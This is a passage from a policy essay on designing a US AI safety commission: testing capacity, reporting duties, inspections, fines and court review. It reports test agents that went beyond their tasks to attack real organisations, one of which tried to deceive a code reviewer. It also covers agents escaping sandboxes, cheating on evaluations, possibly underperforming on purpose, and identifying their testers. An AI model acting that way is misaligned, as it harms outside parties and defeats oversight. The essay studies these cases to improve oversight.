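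The European Union has tried something similar. The AI Act tells developers in broad terms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes how. Independent experts wrote the code with hundreds of participants between the fall of 2024 and July 2025, much less time than the average GAO found for a rule. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can choose another method. Meta refused to sign, so the European AI Office has to assess Meta's own methods against the Act's broad language.

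Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation agrees that Congress shouldn't put today's technical standards into a statute. He prefers the FRONTIER Act's reliance on IVOs, the licensed private assessors, and he expects competition to reward the good ones. This would bring in outside expertise quickly. But IVOs could interpret the same standard differently, and King doesn't explain how their judgments would become common rules. Somebody would have to compare the assessments and publish what they had in common, and a commission would be well placed to do that.

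Thomas also points out that whoever writes the first set of rules may have little incentive to write a second. For an industry body, he proposes a deadline after which the supervising agency could impose its own rule. Congress could put similar pressure on a commission by making its temporary orders expire. The commission could issue the same order to every developer, with published reasons, but the order would lapse after two years unless the commission had replaced it with a rule. Companies would get their chance to comment, and an emergency measure couldn't become permanent by default. Two years is less than GAO's average, but by then the commission would have evidence from every developer about how the order had worked.

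In its first year, the commission could begin drafting rules on subjects it can already describe in standard terms, such as the protection of model weights and test sandboxes. For models that might deceive their developers, the commission would have to start by imposing a broad duty on developers and judging each company's evidence separately until researchers had a reliable test for deception.

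## Could a commission know enough to set sound rules?

A commission needs staff who can find flaws in a developer's evidence. In 2026 the British government had such a team, and the American government had a much smaller one. But neither team had a legal right to access the models it tested, and the tests were becoming outdated faster than agencies write rules.

### What a commission would have to find out

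To set sound safety rules, a commission would need to know what a model can do, how its developer handles it, and which precautions make an accident less likely.

Outsiders can discover a model's abilities by testing it, if they have the model, enough computing power and people who know how to draw out its best performance. Developers do most of the testing, while government institutes and a few nonprofits do some. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of the government institutes whose figures are easy to find. In 2024 AISI argued that government testers have an advantage on national security because they can use information and expertise that others lack.

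Outsiders can see little of how a company handles its models. Test scores don't show, for example, how many employees can copy the weights or whether anyone reads the alerts when an agent misbehaves overnight. A regulator could learn this from inspections, internal records, interviews and incident reports, which require legal powers more than scientific talent.

Nobody knows enough about which precautions work. If a developer installs a filter and no disaster follows, that doesn't show the filter worked, because there might have been no disaster without it. Experiments can help, and AISI has been attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to test how well the monitors resist attack. Comparing incident reports from every developer would also help, though five to ten companies is a small sample.

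### What Britain has built

AISI is part of a British government department and cannot make rules. According to AISI's *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It offers most recruits £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, so it took about two years to triple in size.

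AISI's cyber evaluations are the best evidence of what such a team can learn. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent pursues a target, such as a protected piece of data, over many steps without help. Early in 2026 it ran seven models on two of these ranges. According to AISI's *Blog*, two models had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish by May, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

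In the summer AISI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Two recent open models did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A rule-maker can use the gap to estimate how long restricting a leading closed model would keep a hacking ability from becoming widely available.

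AISI can also test what a model tends to do without being asked. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

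### CAISI's smaller budget

CAISI does similar work with much less money. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as Jane Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The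 ratios differ because Transformer counts a federal loan that brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored a bill that would authorize $20 million, told a hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

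The center has also had trouble with its leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. (The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

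Americans may still be able to staff such a body. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't publish. A commission that inherited CAISI as it stood in late 2026 would start with a good small team and have to multiply its size quickly.

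### Pay and security clearances

In his plan for a supervised industry body, Thomas uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. IFP budgets for an average federal salary of $195,200, about a fifth of that. At the July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said testers could easily earn more in the private sector and proposed hiring talented people for "tours of duty".

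CAISI is allowed to skip the usual competitive hiring because of a "severe shortage of candidates", according to its job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. The notice also lists a possible one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest". An engineer thinking of giving up most of a large salary might reasonably want more security.

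But pay can't fully explain why CAISI is so small. AISI's usual maximum salary is £145,000, or about $190,000, so the two institutes pay roughly the same, yet AISI has more than three times the staff. AISI can recruit more easily partly because salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco. It also offers early access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and a government that listens to the results, which probably matter to people who could earn more elsewhere. The gap between commission and company pay will be the biggest problem when a commission needs someone who has recently trained a frontier model, because very few people have done that and nearly all of them work for the companies.

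Security clearances shrink the pool further. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological testing, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States. The clearances are hard to avoid because, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

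They recommend deciding in advance which ratings to publish, which findings to share only with the developer, and which details of dangerous abilities to classify. A small cleared group could then use intelligence to improve the tests without taking them over. This would work well for evaluating one model but would help less with a general rule, because companies and outside experts can't comment usefully on a requirement if the evidence for it is secret.

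### Access by consent

Companies currently decide, for each release, whether to let a government tester see the model under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Nguyen and colleagues. AISI also depends on companies' goodwill. The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and AISI has a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data. These arrangements have given it better access than most regulators could get without a law. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to see the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, and it may never see a model that the company uses only internally.

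Congress could solve this with a legal right of access, which the European AI Office already has, but its effect would depend on the details. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before each major release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore only delay releases a little.

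With enough staff, the workload looks manageable. Google has proposed that companies submit models up to 30 days before release. If each of five developers released four major models a year, a commission would have 20 to test, usually one or two at a time. Models in internal use and important updates would add to that. But a team of AISI's size could do this work without a bureaucracy as large as the FDA's.

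### How quickly the tests wear out

Even a well-staffed commission with full access would have trouble measuring AI capabilities, because tests can become obsolete quickly. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

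Suppose that in July 2025 a commission had drafted a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 percent on this test. If the rule took four years, the average GAO found, it would take effect in the summer of 2029, almost three years after the test stopped distinguishing the best models. A mathematics test is a poor measure of danger, but tests of dangerous abilities face the same problem. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help was doubling every few months. At one doubling every four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year and, if the trend lasted, about 4,000-fold in four years.

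Some measures fail before models reach the top score. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A commission therefore couldn't yet enforce a rule that applied to models with a 40-hour horizon. Writing longer tasks is slow, partly because someone has to find skilled people to spend days on each one.

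The test questions can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that at least 59.4 percent would reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test is lower, but the faulty problems it found still make up about 16 percent of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Such errors are worse in a safety test than in a contest between products, because a test that marks correct answers as failures makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

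The result also depends on how the tester runs the test. AISI found that models do better when it raises the usual caps on computing power, so a rule would have to specify the cap. It also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In April 2026, an agent that AISI had placed in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to prevent this. If a model can tell who is testing it, its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

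A sensible rule could define the dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and let the commission's staff choose and replace the tests by public notice. Companies would be less certain which tests they would face, but they would know what ability the tests were meant to measure. This approach would also be expensive. In its estimate of $84 million, IFP assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so test-builders can move to other work. The record of the past two years suggests that a commission would need to keep them building new tests.

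### When a test reaches real systems

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an older one in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

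In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, but the reviewer refused. AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert person. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs it took part in.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as evaluators commonly do, to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. The agents had therefore not escaped from anything. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs an agent broke the limits even though it had the instructions it needed, so faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior. AISI could not tell how far the agents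 believed they were in a fictional scenario.

The behavior began on July 25 and went unnoticed for three days. AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran, so the alarm came from general network security. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

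Developers made similar mistakes. The Hugging Face breach began in an OpenAI test, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The people running these tests were among the best in the world at such work. A new commission would start with less experience and might test more capable models.

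A regulator that runs its own dangerous tests can therefore cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent. It would also be awkward for the regulator to penalize a developer for a badly contained test after running one itself. Congress should make the commission's laboratories follow the same containment and reporting rules as the companies, and have an outside body investigate when something goes wrong. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but a statute should require such reviews rather than rely on the institution to arrange them.

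Stricter containment would make the tests somewhat less informative. An agent without internet access may fail at an attack that a criminal using the same model could complete. AISI is trying to keep the tests mostly realistic by adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A commission could also have the companies run the riskiest tests and send its own staff to watch. It would then not need to keep dangerous versions of every developer's model, but the companies would control the setup.

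### Certifying processes

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the regulator certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a particular day. Processes change more slowly than models, so the requirements would last longer. An inspector could check whether the company repeats its tests after each major update, whether alerts reach someone with the authority to stop the model, and whether that person has ever done so. Nguyen and colleagues also want the regulator to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

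However, a company can follow an excellent process and still use a test that misses the danger. AISI had sandboxes, a security team and skilled staff in July, and most inspectors would probably have passed it. Inspectors should therefore test the process as well as read about it, for example by planting a simulated intrusion and timing the response. AISI's work on the companies' internal monitors shows that this is possible when a company cooperates.

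### Safety cases

A regulator could also put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a safety case, which AISI describes as an organized argument for why a system is safe to train or use in a specific setting. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Suppose a developer wants to test a hacking agent that needs some internet access. Its main claim is that the test won't harm anyone outside the company. To support this, it might argue that the agent can reach only the servers on a short list, that a monitor will catch any attempt to go further, and that staff can shut the agent down within two minutes. The evidence might be the results of an attempt to get around the list, the share of planted attacks that the monitor caught, and how long staff took to shut the agent down in a drill. The commission's staff would look for the weakest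 part of this case and refuse permission until the company fixed it.

Safety cases suit a commission because the company, which knows its own systems, produces the evidence. They also put assumptions in writing. If AISI had written in its plans that open internet access was safe because models didn't misuse it, a reviewer could have questioned that assumption when Mythos 5 arrived.

But a safety case can't be stronger than the science behind it. The easiest argument is that a model can't do the harm, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for making that argument about cyberattacks. The argument would no longer be true of the leading models of 2026, so their developers have to argue that their safeguards will hold. In February 2026, though, AISI described an automated method of finding jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems. Low test scores aren't good evidence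 either if a model might be deliberately underperforming. AISI compared ten methods of detecting such underperformance in late 2025, but researchers haven't settled on a reliable one.

A company's lawyers can also make a weak case persuasive, so the commission would still need reviewers as skilled as the engineers who wrote it. It would need fewer than if it had to produce all the evidence itself.

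### Borrowed staff and a levy

Thomas proposes that a commission have a permanent staff and borrow engineers from developers to serve on the committees that draft rules. The engineers would bring current knowledge of how companies train models, which permanent employees lose after a year or two away from the industry. But they would expect to return to a company bound by the rules, and they might learn rivals' secrets in the meantime. They are better suited to building shared testing tools, which Nguyen and colleagues also suggest, than to inspecting a competitor.

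Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for government service, and rules on conflicts of interest. This career model fits poorly with Kratsios's short tours of duty. A commission probably needs both kinds of staff, since short-term recruits know the latest methods and permanent staff remember what a company promised three years ago.

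The government can also get tests from outside companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks produced through a partnership with CAISI. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Outside tests save the government from hiring every specialist, but its own staff still have to check the questions.

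Money is the easiest of these problems to solve. One hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is 1 percent of the combined spending of ten companies that each spend $1 billion a year on AI development, and the largest developers spend far more. Thomas proposes raising the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with a minimum and maximum rate fixed in the statute. The commission would then not depend on Congress for its annual budget, though industry money can create its own bias.

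A levy alone wouldn't let the commission pay more, because federal pay rules would still apply. Thomas thinks Congress would never let civil servants earn $1 million, and he treats this as a reason to prefer a private body. He is probably right about the figure, but Congress has made smaller exceptions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks, gets its funding from charges on banks and sets its own salaries above the ordinary federal scale. AISI's recruitment suggests that a commission wouldn't have to match the companies' pay. If it could offer $300,000 or $400,000 and a legal right to examine models that nobody else outside the companies can see, it could probably hire the hundred or so people it needed.

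## How would a commission find violations, punish them and stop a dangerous model?

Enforcement usually starts when a company reports a problem or an inspector finds one. The regulator then investigates, orders the company to fix it, and may seek a fine. If the danger is urgent, the regulator can suspend the activity first and hold the hearing later, and the company can appeal to a court. Without a regulator, a court can still order changes and award money, but only after somebody has discovered the problem and sued. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how hard it can be to discover such problems.

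### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking abilities, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, adds that the models lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky actions. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to download private code, and they did much of the work within 13 hours. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

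Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, the public broadcaster KQED reported. On July 20 OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, and it said so publicly the next day. It doesn't appear to have published a date on which it told American authorities. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported on July 23 in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

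By May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team had noticed that the company's models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI later conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

In the other incident, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, early on June 19, local time. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after searching through billions of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI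 emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI discovers it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Victim learns of it | By July 16 | September 10–11, from OpenAI's email |
| Security authorities learn of it | No public date | September 15 |

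The agent entered the portal on June 18, U.S. time, and OpenAI sent the email 84 days later, as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reported. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

### What a reporting duty would have changed

A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI learning of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 55 days before that, because the deadline would start only once the company knew. A 72-hour rule like the FRONTIER Act's would have required a report on the breach by August 15, which was 26 days before the email. For Hugging Face, a report due 72 hours after July 20 would have come more than a week after the attack ended.

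Reporting the earlier escape, in May, could have done the most good. A commission that heard about it by May 29 would have had six weeks to ask whether OpenAI had closed the hole. It could also have warned everyone else running similar tests. AISI, the British testing institute, might then have reconsidered giving its agents open internet access before they misbehaved in late July.

But a reporting law helps only if it covers the incident. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to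 get around safety controls, and the agents had evaded restrictions on messaging one another, so it could be read to cover the hack. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the state reporting laws.

The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control even if it causes no injury. However, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Act's clause on deception covers only conduct "outside a designed evaluation", and the Hugging Face agents were in an evaluation. A company's lawyers might argue that the same limit applies to loss of control.

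OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the July attack and probably the Medicare breach, but it doesn't clearly fit the May escape, when the models had defeated only OpenAI's own barriers.

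A better trigger for a report would be any escape from the limits of a test, whether or not it harmed anyone. This would produce many reports, since AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The commission could let companies list minor cases in a monthly summary and require an immediate report only when a model reached an outside system.

Someone also has to read the reports. OpenAI wrote to a public tip inbox that attracted hoaxes and that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A commission could staff a reporting desk around the clock and keep a list of contacts in other governments.

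Confidential reporting would also reduce the conflict between speed and security. OpenAI puts cases that affect another organization on a "Slow Track" for publication. That is sensible if publishing would reveal a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

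Courts don't receive such reports. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, and Services Australia could hardly have sued over a breach it didn't know about.

### Inspectors inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and an AI commission could do the same at the largest developers. An inspector at OpenAI in late May could have read the internal team's alert, asked who was responsible for closing the hole, and told the commission if nobody was. Even without the alert, the inspector could have objected that hacking agents were running with no system to block dangerous actions. Checking for such a system doesn't require much research talent.

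The inspector would probably not have found the Medicare breach in June, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it either. Information Age reported that, to find such cases, the company has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 specialized chips, for more than $500,000 a day. A year of this would cost more than $180 million, well above the cost of a hundred engineers on industry pay. Inspectors therefore can't read the logs themselves, but they can check that the company keeps them, monitors its agents while they run, and finds the simulated intrusions that the inspectors plant.

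In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Such arrangements could bring many of the same benefits sooner than a statute would. But the company can also end them, perhaps just when an evaluator has found something embarrassing.

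Even with a legal right to enter, a commission's inspectors might need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if the employer refuses to let them in, though they don't have to show that a violation is likely. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. Congress could reduce disputes over entry by making access a condition of a developer's license.

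### Investigations and corrective orders

After an incident, a commission can demand records and question employees without filing a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law. If the company refuses to hand over documents, the agency has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. A private plaintiff normally gets such access only after suing, and needs enough facts to keep the judge from dismissing the case.

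The public learned about the May warnings from OpenAI's own report of August 26, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it and for letting outside groups investigate, but it decided what they could see. In July, a commission could have asked for the May alerts and compared the engineers' accounts with the company's.

If the investigation finds a problem, the commission can issue a corrective order, which tells the company what to change. The commission's advantage over a court acting alone is greatest here, because a court needs a plaintiff who faces an injury. In late May there was no obvious plaintiff, because Hugging Face didn't know that another company's agents had found some of its credentials. A commission could have ordered OpenAI to pause hacking tests until it had closed the hole and switched on live monitoring. This would have delayed some research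 by a few weeks and might well have prevented the July attack.

The FRONTIER Act lets an outside assessor recommend a fix and lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it offers little between the two. A leaky sandbox is too serious for a recommendation that the company can answer with a letter, but it would be hard to call an imminent catastrophe. An ordinary power to order repairs would deal with most problems of this kind and reduce the need for emergency orders.

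### How large would the fines have to be?

Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). The figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a full year, but it is still a useful base for comparing fines.

For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for one violation that lasted a year would be $365 million, or about 0.6 percent of revenue. That is an average of $1 million a day, which the company takes in every eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, the European maximum, would be about $2 billion.

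The American fine accrues separately for each violation, however, so six violations that each lasted a year could cost more than the European maximum. If a developer ran 1,200 agents without the monitoring that the law required, the fine could be $1 million a day if this counted as one violation, or $1.2 billion a day if each agent counted separately. Congress or the commission should decide in advance how to count violations, because a company would struggle to decide how much to spend on compliance if the fine could be either trivial or ruinous.

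Even the low count is probably enough to enforce reporting duties. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have faced a $26 million fine for its 26-day delay, or about seven weeks of spending on its log review. If the company thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $2.6 million, which is still much more than the cost of sending a report, though perhaps less than the cost of bad publicity.

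Fines of this size are a weak deterrent against skipping expensive precautions. In the hypothetical example used earlier to test liability, a developer could save $5 billion by leaving out a safeguard, so it would come out ahead after paying either $365 million or $2 billion. The power to suspend a model is a much stronger threat. If a model brought in half of a company's $65 billion annual revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $4 billion in sales, while the maximum fine for a single violation lasting 45 days would be $45 million.

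The commission should use fines, which unlike damages don't require an injury first, to enforce routine duties that are cheap to meet. It should enforce the expensive duties mainly by refusing permission to train, use or release a model until the developer complies.

### Who may impose a fine?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", roughly the kinds of claim that English courts tried before juries in the 18th century. This limits the fines an agency can impose through its own hearings.

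The SEC imposed a $300,000 penalty in-house on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he was entitled to a jury, because only courts of law could traditionally impose penalties meant to punish, and because securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud.

The Court had reached the opposite result in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977). After workers died at two sites, a federal agency fined the employers for breaking workplace safety standards. The Court allowed the fines without a jury trial because Congress had created new duties that the common law didn't recognize. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished the older case but didn't overrule it.

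An AI commission's fines could fall on either side of this line. A duty to report an escape within 72 hours, or to run a particular test before using a model internally, looks like a workplace safety standard, while a duty to take "reasonable precautions" looks more like negligence, which juries have decided for centuries. If the commission started with broad principles and wrote specific rules later, its in-house fines would therefore be most vulnerable at the start. No court has yet decided how the line applies to AI safety rules.

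A later U.S. Supreme Court ruling, *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), offers a safer design for penalties. The Federal Communications Commission had assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. On June 4, the Court upheld the procedure 8 to 1 because the orders didn't oblige the companies to pay. A company can ignore such an order, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. At trial, a jury considers the whole case afresh, giving no weight to the agency's factual findings. Until the company pays or loses in court, the agency can't charge interest, seize assets or hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings.

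Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the government must go to court whenever it seeks to take someone's property, according to TV Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Levy Fines*. Because the other eight justices upheld the FCC's procedure, Congress could copy it with some confidence. Congress would have to write it into the statute, since the procedure is "somewhat unusual among federal agencies", according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026).

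The procedure is slow. News reports revealed the problem with location data in 2018, the agency issued its preliminary notices in 2020 and its final orders in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. A frontier developer could release many generations of models in eight years. The Justice Department may also decide not to sue, so a president could protect a favored company by leaving its fine uncollected. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the commission's own lawyers sue.

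These limits apply to fines. Orders to stop doing something traditionally came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. A commission could therefore probably still issue corrective orders and suspend licenses after its own hearings, and would need a jury only to collect a contested fine.

### Stopping a model by agency order or court order

An agency can stop a model within hours, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June. Courts can be almost as fast. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day of the request, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. But the government's lawyers would first have to turn technical evidence into sworn statements that a judge can follow, which might take a few days. Neither kind of order would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face once it was under way, because the agents did much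 of the damage in 13 hours. Only the company's own monitoring could have stopped it. Such orders are useful when there is a warning, as there was in May, or when a danger will continue for weeks.

The standard of proof makes more difference than speed. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $4 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe in that period is more than 0.4 percent. (The real threshold may be lower, because customers can switch to another developer, so lost sales overstate the cost to society.) But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court said that someone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A judge who applied that test strictly would refuse to stop a model with a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, although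 the expected harm would be $50 billion. Congress could give judges a different standard for AI, but it would have to do so explicitly.

An agency order works best when the evidence is technical and incomplete. For example, a developer's logs might show an unreleased model copying parts of its own weights to an outside server, while the company insists that this was an authorized backup. Agency engineers who already know the company's systems could examine the server's access rules that night. The agency could order the company to disconnect the model, then lift the order the next day if the explanation proved true. A judge without technical staff would have to choose between rival experts.

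The Fable 5 affair illustrates the strongest argument for a court order, because the government never published a finding to support its restrictions. A judge would have made the government explain what the jailbreak let an attacker do that weaker models didn't. Federal judges hold office for life, so a president can't dismiss one for ruling against the government. The protection is incomplete, since judges often defer to officials on national security and might see the key evidence only in a closed hearing.

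Agencies can also abuse short emergency powers by renewing them. The SEC may suspend trading in a stock for ten days without a hearing, and in the 1970s it suspended trading in one company's stock for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the statute didn't allow this. The FRONTIER Act guards against this tactic by banning repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

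Congress could let the commission stop a model at once, but have the order lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. The judge would ask whether the commission had sound technical grounds for thinking the risk too high, and would not require proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not. A mistaken or vindictive order would then cost the company ten days of sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could wait up to 45 days before a court would hear any claim except a constitutional one. The ten-day limit would, however, force the commission's engineers to prepare for court while they were still investigating.

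### Appeals

A company that loses before a commission can normally appeal to a federal court. The court checks whether the evidence supports the commission's findings and whether the commission followed the law, but doesn't repeat the investigation. This division of labor is close to the one Landis wanted, though in 2024 the Supreme Court gave judges more of the job of interpreting statutes. It rejected "Chevron deference", under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

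A commission could therefore expect some deference on whether a monitor had failed, but not on whether the failure counted as a "loss of control" under the statute. That makes the statute's definitions more important. If Congress leaves such terms vague so that the commission's specialists can define them, it should expressly give the commission that power.

An appeal can take years, so someone also has to decide whether the order stays in force in the meantime. The commission should have to review a suspension regularly and withdraw it once the company has fixed the problem. The commission can do this on its own initiative, whereas a court usually waits for a party to ask.

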